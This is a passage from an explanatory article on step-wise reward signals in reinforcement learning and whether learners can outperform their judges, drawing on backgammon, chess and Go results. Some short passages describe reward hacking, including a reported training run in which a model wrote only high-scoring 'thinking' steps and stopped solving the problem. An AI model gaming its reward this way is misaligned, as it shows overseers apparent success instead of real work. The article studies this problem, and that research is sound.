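# Step-wise reward signals and superhuman performance: how far does it help that judging is easier than inventing?

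## What are step-wise rewards, and what counts as superhuman?

A step-wise reward is a score that an AI system receives during training for one unit of its work, such as a move in a game, a line of a mathematical solution or an hour of an agent's research. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as who won the game. Developers train game programs and language models with both. Step-wise rewards are attractive partly because a person can give them even when the final result comes years later or never. They also raise the larger hope that a system trained on human verdicts on its steps might end up better than the humans who gave them, since many people find it easier to recognise a good step than to come up with one. Researchers disagree about how far this could go.

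### Learning from rewards

Both kinds of reward come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares it to a child learning to ride a bicycle. Nobody tells the child the correct angle for the handlebars, and the child wobbles, falls and adjusts. Formally, the system starts in a situation (a "state"), takes a step (an "action"), receives a number as its reward, and arrives in a new situation. The rule it uses to choose each step is its policy. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network that gives each possible step a probability, and training makes the steps that earned more reward more likely.

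Suppose a language model gets this school problem: "A box holds 6 eggs. Anna buys 4 boxes and drops 3 eggs. How many are left whole?" It writes three lines: "4 × 6 = 24", "24 − 3 = 21", "The answer is 21". *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats solutions of this kind as reinforcement learning, counting each line as a step. The situation is the problem plus the lines written so far.

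A reward covers one moment, but the learner normally tries to increase the return, which is the total of all rewards from now on. With three steps left, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The action value of a step is the expected return if the learner takes that step now and follows a given policy afterwards.

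Suppose the model gets its first line right two-thirds of the time. It then reaches a correct answer 90% of the time if the first line was right, and never if it was wrong. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for everything else, then "4 × 6 = 24" has an action value of 0.9 and a wrong first line has an action value of 0. Before the model writes anything, the value is the weighted average of the two, ⅔ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0 = 0.6.

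### Two choices that are easy to confuse

A model's work can be scored by its final answer or line by line. Scoring the answer is easy because a program can compare it with the answer key, but it can miss mistakes and correct steps along the way. Suppose the problem is 4 × 6 − 3. A model that writes "4 × 6 = 25" and then "25 − 3 = 21" gets full marks because its two errors cancel. A model that writes "4 × 6 = 24" and then "24 − 3 = 20" gets nothing, even though its first line is correct. Scoring line by line catches both cases, but someone or something has to read every line. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) describes outcome reward, which scores only the answer, as the special case of step-wise reward in which every intermediate score is zero.

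The other choice is which rewards a step gets credit for. In full-horizon training, which is ordinary reinforcement learning, each step gets credit for its own reward and the rewards that come after it. In one-step training, also called myopic, each step gets credit only for its own reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) writes the contrast as two objectives. The full-horizon policy maximises the immediate reward plus the expected sum of later ones, while the one-step policy maximises the immediate reward alone, which is the same as setting the discount factor γ to 0.

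The choices are independent, so there are four combinations. The table shows the credit that lines one, two and three receive in each, with γ set to 1. A line scores 1 if it and every line before it are correct, and a correct final answer scores 1 under outcome reward.

| Attempt | Outcome reward, one-step | Outcome reward, full-horizon | Step-wise reward, one-step | Step-wise reward, full-horizon |
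|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct (24, 21, 21) | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Slip in line two (24, 20, 20) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Errors that cancel (25, 21, 21) | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Outcome reward with one-step credit is nearly useless here, since the first two lines never receive any reward. Much of today's reasoning training uses outcome reward with full-horizon credit. One example is the widely used algorithm GRPO, which *PAMT* (2026), a paper on machine translation, describes as assigning the reward to the last token (the last word or word fragment) and giving every token before it the same credit.

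The line "4 × 6 = 24" appears in both of the first two attempts. With step-wise reward, one-step training gives it 1 both times, while full-horizon training gives it 3 when the rest of the attempt went well and 1 when it didn't. Passing later rewards back to earlier steps lets a learner discover sacrifices that bring a benefit ten moves later, but also early moves that set up an undeserved reward. Setting up an undeserved reward is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers would reject if they understood it.

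Adding up step scores can favor longer solutions, because they have more scores to add. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports a training run in which the model learned to write only "thinking" steps, which scored well, and stopped solving the problem. It proposes crediting each step with the lowest score from that step to the end, instead of the sum of those scores.

Researchers usually call step-wise reward "process supervision", but the meaning of the term has changed. David Lindner, one of the researchers behind the one-step training method MONA, described the change in a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. Some people used to mean one-step training by the term. People who now use it about reasoning models, Lindner said, typically mean rewarding individual steps while still optimising the sum of those rewards.

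The papers fit that account. In their step-reward runs, Uesato and colleagues (2022) treated each step as a separate episode. The model proposed 96 candidates for the next line, kept the one with the highest score, and continued from there. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, Byrnes established, after a 7,000-word comment thread, what Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, meant by "process-based supervision". He meant a one-step scheme in which a judge assesses a proposed step before anyone carries it out, and the training signal changes only what the system did since the previous step. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) also uses the term "process supervision", but it credits each token with the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that follow.

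"Process supervision" can also refer to work that involves no reinforcement learning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) applied it only to the model that does the judging, then used that model to pick the best of many finished solutions. Anyone citing a result about "process supervision" as evidence for or against one-step training has to check which kind the experimenters used.

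### Correct steps and promising steps

A score for the line "4 × 6 = 24" can measure whether the line is true or whether it helps solve the problem. Uesato and colleagues trained a scoring model for each. One predicted, after every line, whether the steps so far were correct, and the other whether the solution would end in the right answer.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that a useful step-wise reward should measure progress, which they define as the chance of success after the step minus the chance before it. In the egg problem, "4 × 6 = 24" raises the chance from 0.6 to 0.9, so its progress is +0.3. Restating the question is correct but makes no progress. A model also sometimes has to write a clumsy or even false line on its way to the solution, and a judge that rewards only true lines would train it not to. In failed solutions, *Good Learners Think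 Their Thinking* (2025) does not penalise thoughts that don't match the answer, so as not to suppress useful ideas that the model had yet to work out.

Unlike a step's correctness, its promise depends on who will finish the job. Setlur and colleagues point out that a very capable solver can succeed from almost any starting point, even a useless one, so if progress is measured by the change in that solver's chance of success, nearly every step scores zero. The same happens with a very weak solver, which fails from everywhere. A step that helps one solver may also be a bad choice for another, as with an opening move in a game that only a brilliant player can follow up.

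Human labels tend to mix correctness with promise. Lightman and colleagues asked for a positive label when a step was "correct and reasonable", and allowed a neutral one for a poor suggestion that was technically valid. Uesato and colleagues asked their annotators to find the first major mistake, and counted as a mistake any step that would have to be undone to reach the right answer, even if nothing in it was false. Mixing the two does little harm in school mathematics. In chess or Go, scoring correctness would be useless, because every legal move is "correct" and the skill is in choosing promising ones. Research is probably closer to Go, since a valid experiment can still waste a year.

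A judge who scores how promising a step is, without waiting to see what it leads to, is giving a forecast, which Farquhar and colleagues call approval. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an early argument for judging steps, illustrates this with an AI that advises a business. One could train the AI on returns, so that it learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight, or train it to make decisions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor who has AI tools for a thorough assessment. One-step training on approval need not produce short-sighted systems, because the judge supplies the foresight. As Filan remarked to Lindner, if the approval score were exactly the action value of the real reward, one-step training on it would amount to ordinary reinforcement learning. Real judges only approximate that value, and most of the argument is about how much the error matters.

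### Who judges, and how long a step is

The simplest way to judge each line is to have a person read it, but this is slow. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions, and a single large training run can produce far more lines than that. So developers usually train a model, called a process reward model, on the labels and use it to score the lines. It works quickly and without fatigue, but it can reproduce errors in the labels and add some of its own.

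A team can judge better than one person can. Lindner suggested to Filan that a group of experts might debate a surprising Go move before scoring it. Farquhar and colleagues go further and list prediction markets, tournaments and entire research projects as possible sources of approval, since scoring in training can take much longer than would be practical in live use.

An exact checker is a judge whose verdict is right by construction, such as Lean, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. A learner can practise against one indefinitely. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by humans, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. Lean can certify that a step is valid, but not that it brings a proof closer.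 The learner has to estimate that some other way, such as from experience of which proof attempts eventually succeeded.

The designer chooses the length of a step, which might be a single token, a line or a working session. For an agent on a research task, Lindner proposed judging its approach after about an hour instead of its result after a day. Lindner also noted that the standard way of training chatbots on human preferences is already close to one-step training, because it usually scores a single response. Longer steps give the system more room to find something the judge would never have thought of, but also to do something the judge can't follow.

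### Imitation, and three bars for "superhuman"

The natural baseline is imitation. For the egg problem, developers show the model a solution that a person wrote and train it to make those words more probable. This training never evaluates the model's own attempts. Silver and Sutton accept that imitation reproduces many human abilities competently, but think it unlikely to go beyond them on many important tasks. Lindner places judged steps between imitation and full outcome training, since the system can propose things the judge would not have done and the judge only has to recognize that they are better.

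How much that freedom achieves depends on the standard of comparison. The lowest standard is to do the task better than the judge does. A Go program that learned from a good amateur's scores and reached professional strength would meet it easily, but nobody would call the program superhuman in the ordinary sense. A higher standard is to beat the best individual, as a chess program does when it defeats the world champion. The highest is to beat the best organised group, meaning a laboratory or a whole research community, with its tools and several years to work. People rarely make this last comparison in games, but it may be the only one that matters in science, since most discoveries already come from groups.

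How high the bars are depends on who or what scores the steps. Outperforming the judge proves little if the judge is one amateur, but if it is the best team in the world, the system has outperformed everyone. With an exact checker such as Lean, the lowest bar loses its meaning, because Lean proves nothing unaided. The judge's own scores can't show that a system has passed any of the bars, because a system that has merely learned to please its judge also scores high. Other evidence is needed, such as games won or predictions that came true.

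Lindner often reads a student's research proposal and recognizes a great idea that Lindner would not have had. Proponents can argue that a system trained on thousands of such judgments could become much better at research than the person making them. They can add that if a panel of stronger researchers did the judging, with time to deliberate, the system might become far better than the best human while taking only steps that people had understood and endorsed.

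Sceptics argue that a judge who has not seen the consequences can reward only what already looks good, so the system "cannot discover better strategies that are underappreciated by the human rater". Silver and Sutton conclude that such prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. Their historical comparison is hard to dismiss. An agent that learned from the reasoning and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits. People got past each such way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and observing the results.

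## Can a learner outperform the judge who scores its steps?

A learner can provably outperform the judge if the scores are good enough. Suppose each score is the step's action value under the judge's own policy, meaning the expected result if the learner takes that step and the judge finishes the job. A learner that always takes the best-scored step will do at least as well as the judge would alone. It will do better if it reaches situations where some step scores higher than the one the judge would have chosen. So the ceiling Silver and Sutton have in mind can't simply be the judge's own level of play.

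### The policy improvement theorem

The policy improvement theorem is in the standard textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto. Let V(s) be the outcome the judge can expect from situation s, and let Q(s, a) be the action value of step a there, which is the outcome the judge can expect if it takes that step and then follows its own policy. The study notes *Policy Improvement Theorem (Sutton & Barto)* (2021) state that if a second policy chooses a step with Q(s, a) ≥ V(s) in every situation, then its expected outcome from every situation is at least V(s).

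Taking the best-scored step always meets this condition. V(s) is the average of the action values of the steps the judge might take, weighted by how likely the judge is to take each one. The highest of those values can't be lower than their average.

To prove the theorem, let the judge take over later and later. If the learner takes only the first step, the expected result is Q(s₁, a₁), which is at least V(s₁). Now let the learner take the second step as well. From the second situation onwards the expected result used to be V(s₂), and it becomes Q(s₂, a₂), which is no lower. Each further postponement leaves the expected result the same or raises it, until the learner is doing the whole task. With r for the rewards, E for an average over chance events, and H steps in total:

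V(s₁) ≤ Q(s₁, a₁) = E[r₁ + V(s₂)] ≤ E[r₁ + Q(s₂, a₂)] = E[r₁ + r₂ + V(s₃)] ≤ … ≤ E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

The last expression is the learner's own expected result.

Since such scores already account for what happens after a step, one-step training is enough, and Farquhar and colleagues use the theorem to defend their one-step method, MONA. They consider an expert whose approval of a step equals the value of the resulting situation if the expert takes over from there. Adding this approval to the immediate reward gives exactly Q(s, a), so the trained policy is at least as good as the expert. They call this a "1-step improvement" over the expert and perfect imitation a "0-step" one. They also prove that if the approval instead assumes optimal play after the step, the trained policy is itself optimal. They present this second result as an existence proof, and it assumes a judge who already knows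 how a perfect player would fare from every situation.

A learner can outperform its judge by finding steps that the judge would score highly but would not have thought of. People think of a few candidates and pick one, while a learner can put thousands in front of them over the course of training. If a judge did consider every option, they would take the best-scored step themselves, and the learner could not do better.

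### Small gains add up

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, define the advantage of a step as Q(s, a) − V(s). It is the amount by which the step improves on what the judge would have done at that point. The learner's whole lead over the judge is the sum of the advantages of the steps it takes:

learner's expected result − judge's expected result = E[A(s₁, a₁) + A(s₂, a₂) + … + A(s_H, a_H)]

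Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, credit this equation, the performance difference lemma, to Howard's work of 1960 and to Kakade and Langford. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) has a short proof. On average, an advantage equals the reward for the step, plus the value of the next situation, minus the value of the current one. Summing these along one attempt cancels the intermediate values, because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. This leaves the total reward the learner collected minus V(s₁), the result the judge could have expected from the start.

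If the judge would win a game half the time, and the learner makes 40 moves that are each on average half a percentage point better than the judge's choice, the learner wins 50 + 40 × 0.5 = 70% of the time. None of those moves has to be brilliant, or even look different in kind from the judge's.

However, the sum runs over the situations the learner reaches, and the judge might never have been in them. As the learner improves, it tends to need scores in situations the judge knows less well. Some algorithms, such as AggreVaTe, do provide the expert's action values along the learner's own path, as the theorem assumes. Viano and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the learner must infer those values from the expert's choices. They proved that an important class of such learners can fall short of the expert even with unlimited recordings of the expert. These learners aim to match the expert's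 results without visiting the same situations, so the recordings don't cover the situations they reach.

### Why a fixed judge gives only one round

Suppose a player has three possible moves. The judge would play A, which wins 50% of the time. The judge hadn't thought of B, but scores it at 60% when the learner proposes it. The judge scores C at only 30%, because it would play badly after C. But one follow-up to C wins 90% of the time, and the judge would recognise it once C had been played.

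| First move | Win rate if the judge plays on | Win rate if the improved policy plays on |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 60% |
| C | 30% | 90% |

A learner trained on the scores in the middle column picks B and wins 60% of its games, ten percentage points more than the judge. If training also includes the position after C, the winning follow-up scores 90% there, and the learner learns to play it, though it still picks B first. The right-hand column shows the scores for the first moves when they are judged by how the improved policy would continue. With these scores, the learner switches to C and wins 90% of its games.

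The judge in this story never gives C more than 30%, however long the training lasts, because the score describes what would happen if the judge played on. A fixed judge therefore gives one round of improvement. For a second round, someone has to rescore the moves by how well the improved learner would do after them. A program can do this by letting the improved learner play out the games, and the game program AlphaZero repeated such rounds until it was far stronger than any human. A human judge would have to predict how a stronger player would continue, which is much harder. Still, a judge who had watched the learner win from the position after C might well revise the score.

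In lecture notes on reinforcement learning, Poupart (2025) proves that, with exact scores, each round produces a policy at least as good as the one before, and that the process reaches the best possible policy after finitely many rounds. In a small example in the notes with four situations, this happens quickly. One round raises the value of the worst situation from 0 to 31.6, and a second round changes nothing.

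Even the second round in the A/B/C example depends on the learner having practised the position after C, and a learner that has settled on B has no reason to choose C. Kakade and Langford describe this as a general weakness of methods that learn only from the learner's own attempts. Improving at a situation that rarely comes up barely changes the average result, so training gives it little weight, even when the best strategy requires passing through it. They propose starting some of the training from a wide range of situations.

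Another way to find C is to score longer steps. A judge who sees C together with its follow-up can score the pair at 90%, with no second round. *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains* (Li and Bertsekas, 2024) has an example with the same structure. The aim is to find the most probable sequence of states, and the base policy always moves to the most probable next state. From state 1, the chain stays put with a probability of, say, 0.6 and moves to state 2 with 0.4. From state 2, it returns to state 1 with 0.6 or moves to state 3 with 0.4, and it never leaves state 3. Over ten moves, the base policy stays in state 1, a sequence with a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Going to state 3 and staying there has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. Scoring two moves together finds this sequence, but scoring one move at a time misses it, because the base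 policy would turn back at state 2, which makes moving there look worse than staying in state 1.

Li and Bertsekas report that looking further ahead almost always helps in practice, but there are artificial exceptions. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a decision problem in which a learner that optimises one step earns 91 and one that optimises two steps earns −91. The two-step learner pursues a medium-term gain that turns out badly later.

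### What wrong scores cost

Real scores are never exact. Suppose each one is within ε of the true action value. The learner picks the step with the highest score, which must have scored at least as high as the judge's own choice. In the worst case the score flatters the learner's step by ε and undersells the judge's step by ε:

true value of learner's step ≥ its score − ε ≥ score of judge's step − ε ≥ true value of judge's step − 2ε

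The learner can therefore fall below the judge by at most 2ε per step. If ε is 3 percentage points, move A might have a true win rate of 50% but a score of 47%, while move D has a true win rate of 45% but a score of 48%. The learner plays D and loses 5 points, which is within the limit of 6.

Losses add up just as gains do, so over H steps the learner can end up 2εH below the judge. In a 40-move game with scores off by at most one percentage point, the loss can reach 80 points, which makes the guarantee useless. For tasks without a fixed end, Kakade and Langford give the corresponding limit as 2γε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest error in the estimated value of a situation. With γ = 0.99, this is 198ε. Singh and Yee, who tightened an earlier bound of this type by Dimitri Bertsekas, concluded more optimistically that small errors cannot produce arbitrarily bad performance.

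These are worst cases, and they require the judge's errors to mislead the learner at every step. But choosing the highest-scoring step tends to favor overrated ones, and the top score is more likely to belong to an overrated step when there are many candidates. Proposing more candidates brings in more good steps that the judge had not come up with, but also more bad ones that look good.

Suppose each of the judge's scores is off by at most ε. If the learner departs from the judge's choice only when another step scores more than 2ε higher, that step must truly be better, so the learner can't do worse than the judge. But the learner misses any improvement that scores within this margin, and setting the margin requires knowing ε.

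Kakade and Langford proposed a softer version, in which the learner follows the best-scored steps with a small probability α and otherwise keeps to its old policy. The gain is roughly proportional to α and the possible damage to α², so with a small enough α, the policy improves as long as the new steps are better on average, even if some are worse. But progress can be very slow. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an average advantage of 0.04, the guaranteed gain from one update is 0.04²/8 = 0.0002.

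In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) multiply each estimated advantage by τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is how much true advantages typically vary and σ² is how noisy that estimate is. An estimate is halved when its noise equals the typical variation in true advantages, and a very noisy one hardly changes the policy. This rule improved overall performance in their experiments, which included chess, Go on a small board and simulated control tasks. It assumes that errors are unbiased and independent from one step to the next, so it cannot correct for a human judge who always underrates a certain kind of move.

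### One round of improvement in backgammon

The theorem guarantees improvement but does not quantify it. Some of the clearest measurements come from backgammon, in Tesauro and Galperin's *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (1996, reposted 2025). Their judge was a "base player", a program with a fixed policy. To score a legal move, their system made the move and then played the game to the end many times with random dice, with the base player choosing every later move for both sides. The average outcome estimates the move's action value under the base player's policy. The system then played the move with the best score. It computed the scores afresh at each turn, and no new network was trained on them. Tesauro and Galperin describe the method as basically a single step of policy iteration.

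Three of the base players were simple neural networks, trained on expert data, that played at beginner to intermediate level. They played against TD-Gammon 2.1, a strong program, at its basic setting without lookahead. A normal win counts one point, and special wins count two or three.

| Base player | Points per game, alone | Points per game, after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network | −0.52 | −0.01 |
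| Same network with noise added | −0.65 | −0.02 |
| Simple network with extra board features | −0.32 | +0.04 |

The noisy network was roughly as good as a human beginner, and after one round it was about even with a strong advanced player. The statistical error on the improved scores is about 0.02 points.

Matches took a lot of computing time, so Tesauro and Galperin also measured the average loss per move on about 800 test positions. The loss is the number of points a player gives up by not choosing the best move.

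| Base player | Loss per move, alone | Loss per move, after one round | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 | 2.5 times |
| Simple network | 0.040 | 0.0124 | 3.2 times |
| Same network with noise added | 0.0665 | 0.0175 | 3.8 times |
| Simple network with extra board features | 0.0291 | 0.00749 | 3.9 times |
| Small network trained by self-play | 0.0152 | 0.00318 | 4.8 times |
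| TD-Gammon 2.1 | 0.0120 | 0.00181 | 6.6 times |

Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the world's best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006 points per move on this test. By that estimate, one round took the best of the simple networks from a loss of 0.0291 points per move to just short of the top human level, and took TD-Gammon well past it. The random player also improved, but remained far worse than every network in the table. The result of one round depends heavily on how strong the judge is at the start, and in these data the stronger players improved by a larger proportion. The size of the gains surprised Tesauro and Galperin.

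They advised some suspicion about the last row. TD-Gammon had produced the data used to grade the test positions, so the test may favour a player built on the same network. This is less of a problem for the small self-play network, although TD-Gammon graded it too, and its figure of 0.00318 is still below the human one. The human figure was an estimate, however, and they wrote only that these players "may actually be exhibiting superhuman playing ability".

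All these scores came from simulated play. Competing moves in backgammon often differ by only about 0.01 points, so separating them takes ten thousand or more simulated games per move, and the base player had to make about a million decisions to evaluate a single one. Nobody who scores a step by looking at it does anything comparable. The two self-play networks were too slow to finish so many games, so the system stopped each simulation after 7 or 11 steps and used the network's own estimate of the position it had reached. This still relies on judgment, but it is probably easier to judge who is winning several moves later. The experiment is good evidence that accurate action values can make a player better than its judge, and even better than the best humans, in one round. It doesn't show that a person's forecasts are accurate enough to do the same, and a research project has no simulator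 that could replace those forecasts.

### Averaging out mistakes

A learner can also outperform its judge when no step is scored by the results it leads to. Some human mistakes vary from one attempt to the next and from person to person. A system that learns from many human decisions can pick up what they have in common without copying these mistakes.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed that a network can play chess better than anyone it learned from. They trained language-model-style networks to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. The training data included the moves and who won, but no ratings or scores. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500.

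They did so only at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how strongly the network favours its most probable move. At a temperature of 1, the network plays each move about as often as the players did. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their idealised setting such a network can't beat the best player it learned from, because its expected result is the average of the players' results. Near a temperature of 0, it always plays the move the players chose most often, which amounts to a vote among them.

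If 40% of players find the right move in a position and the other 60% split evenly among six wrong moves, the network is right 40% of the time at a temperature of 1. Near 0 it is right every time, because the right move is the most common one. Most of the benefit in the chess experiment came from a small number of positions like this. Lowering the temperature raised a chess engine's estimate of the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment.

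The third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions and found less variety as the rating limit rose. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays roughly like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. The 1500 player's remaining weakness comes from gaps in knowledge, and their peers have the same gaps. They also say that the effect offers no evidence of a model finding "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising".

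These networks imitated moves, but errors in scores average out in the same way. A process reward model trained on many annotators' labels learns something close to their average verdict, which is more reliable than a single annotator on a bad day. Even with one judge, random lapses tend to cancel over thousands of scores. Averaging therefore shrinks the random part of ε, which makes the policy improvement guarantee more useful.

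### Why shared mistakes stay

If the 60% in the chess example all fall for the same trap, the most common move is wrong, and a network that plays it is wrong every time, which is worse than copying a randomly chosen player. Averaging scores has the same problem. If each judge's score is the true value plus an error that all the judges share plus a random error of their own, the average over n judges keeps the shared error in full, while the random part shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With random errors of typically 10 points and a shared error of 20, averaging a hundred judges reduces the random error to 1 point and leaves the shared error at 20. If nobody on the panel would find the follow-up to move C, the panel scores C at about 30% however many members it has.

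*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among N voters as p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where p is each voter's probability of being right and ρ is the correlation between any two voters in being right. If ρ is zero, the variance falls towards zero as N grows, and the majority of a large panel is almost certainly right, provided p is above one half. If ρ is positive, adding voters never brings the variance below p(1 − p)ρ.

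Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, show that averaging can correct many errors when those errors are independent. They created 100 simulated experts who each knew only 20% of a set of invented facts and held randomly wrong beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on the experts' writings correctly answered more than 80% of questions about these facts. But Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions. Even then, a model can outperform its sources if people write mostly about what they know, so that lawyers write most of the text on law, or if it can combine facts that different experts hold separately. In both cases, someone in the group must already know each fact.

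AI judges share many of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge, for instance, whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The reference answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, and a panel of k judges is worth k/(1 + (k − 1) × 0.391) independent votes. That is 2.18 votes for nine judges and about 2.6 for an unlimited panel. The nine together were right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Weighting the votes more cleverly closed at most 11% of that gap. The best single judge got 71.8%, and on two similar tests the best judge clearly beat the panel. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. Kohli counts every departure from the human majority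 as an error, so these figures leave out mistakes that the models share with people.

Better judges may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more strongly correlated errors, as do models from the same developer. Results on legal questions look similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority outvoted it on many of those.

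## How did game programs pass human level with move-by-move signals?

Hardly any of the best game programs learned from human verdicts on moves, so mistakes that human judges share did little to hold these programs back. The programs that learned backgammon, Go and chess through self-play scored each move or position with their own estimates, which training kept correcting against the results of finished games.

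### Backgammon without a human judge

*A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (Tesauro and Sejnowski, 1987) describes neural networks that learned to predict a human expert's scores, from −100 to +100, for moves in a large set of sample positions. This is close to one-step training on a fixed human judge, and the networks reached an intermediate-to-advanced level. Tesauro's next program, Neurogammon, learned to copy the moves from 400 games he had played against himself. It played at a strong intermediate level and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

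*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a later program, TD-Gammon, which learned by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates the expected result from a given position. The program scores the position that each legal move leads to and plays the move with the best score. The same network is used for both sides.

At first the estimates are worthless, because the network starts with random weights. Temporal-difference learning improves them by comparing each estimate with the next one. Suppose the network gives White a 50% chance of winning, and one move later gives White 60%. The later estimate is usually a little better informed, since the game is closer to its end, so training moves the first estimate towards 60%. If the estimate after that is 55%, training lowers the second one slightly. The last estimate of the game has no successor, and training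 moves it towards the actual result. With Y for the estimates, the rule is:

change in weights = α × (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × (∇Yₜ + λ∇Yₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Yₜ₋₂ + …)

Here α is a small number that sets the learning speed, and ∇Y is the direction that moves the weights to raise that estimate. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly a surprise also corrects earlier estimates in the same game. With λ = 0.5, the estimate just before the surprise gets the full correction, the one before it gets half, and the one before that gets a quarter. Over many games, information about who won spreads backwards from the final positions to the opening.

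The first self-play games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in human games. Yet after 200,000 games, a network given only the raw board played as well as Neurogammon. Tesauro then added the board features hand-designed for Neurogammon, such as the strength of a blockade, which made the network far stronger than any earlier program. These features gave TD-Gammon human knowledge about how to describe the board, but no human opinions about which moves were good.

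| Version | Opponents | Games | Net result in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Three world-class players | 51 | −13 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | −7 |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie, a former world champion | 40 | −1 |

TD-Gammon lost a 100-game series against the world champion by 8 points in 1998, so by results alone it was just below the best humans. Kit Woolsey, who was ranked third in the world, analysed dozens of its games and concluded that it was better than humans at judging complex positions but worse in some technical ones, where a person can calculate the right play.

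In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled a double 4 and used half of it to bring two checkers forward into a blocking position. Three world-class commentators approved, and Tesauro found it hard to imagine a good human player doing anything else. TD-Gammon rated it better to advance two checkers from the far end of the board. When it played both options out many times, its choice came out nearly a tenth of a point better, a large difference for a single move. TD-Gammon was evaluating its own choice, but most experts accepted the result, which implies that a learner trained on the commentators' approval would have learned the worse play.

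TD-Gammon's own scores were also not very accurate. They were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, while choosing between good moves often requires much finer distinctions. According to Tesauro, the network could still choose well because the candidate moves in a position lead to very similar boards, so it misjudges them all by about the same amount. If two moves are really worth 0.30 and 0.27 points and the network scores them 0.42 and 0.39, it still picks the right one. The guarantee that a learner falls at most 2ε per step below its judge is therefore too pessimistic for such errors, because only differences in error between the candidates can change the choice. The same would apply to a human judge who overrates every proposal by about the same amount.

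Scoring every position may not have been essential. Pollack and Blair, in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998), developed a competitive backgammon player without temporal-difference learning. They started with a network whose weights were all zero, had it play against slightly altered copies of itself, and adjusted it when a copy won. They credited TD-Gammon's success to self-play and the nature of backgammon. Their player was much weaker than TD-Gammon, so the per-position signal probably helped a good deal.

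### AlphaGo: human proposals, self-play scores

Go is harder to score than backgammon. AlphaGo, a program by the company DeepMind, started from human games. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a first network to predict the human move in 30 million positions from an online Go server. It was right on 57.0% of new positions.

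A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself. Training made every move of a won game more likely and every move of a lost game less likely, so this stage used outcome reward with full-horizon credit and no scores for individual moves. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Without lookahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program, compared with 11% for the best previous network trained only on human moves.

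The scores came from a third network, which estimated who would win from a given position. When the team trained it on human games, it memorised their results. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones, which is worse than calling every position even. Silver and colleagues then generated 30 million self-play games and trained it on one position from each, which reduced the error on new positions to 0.234.

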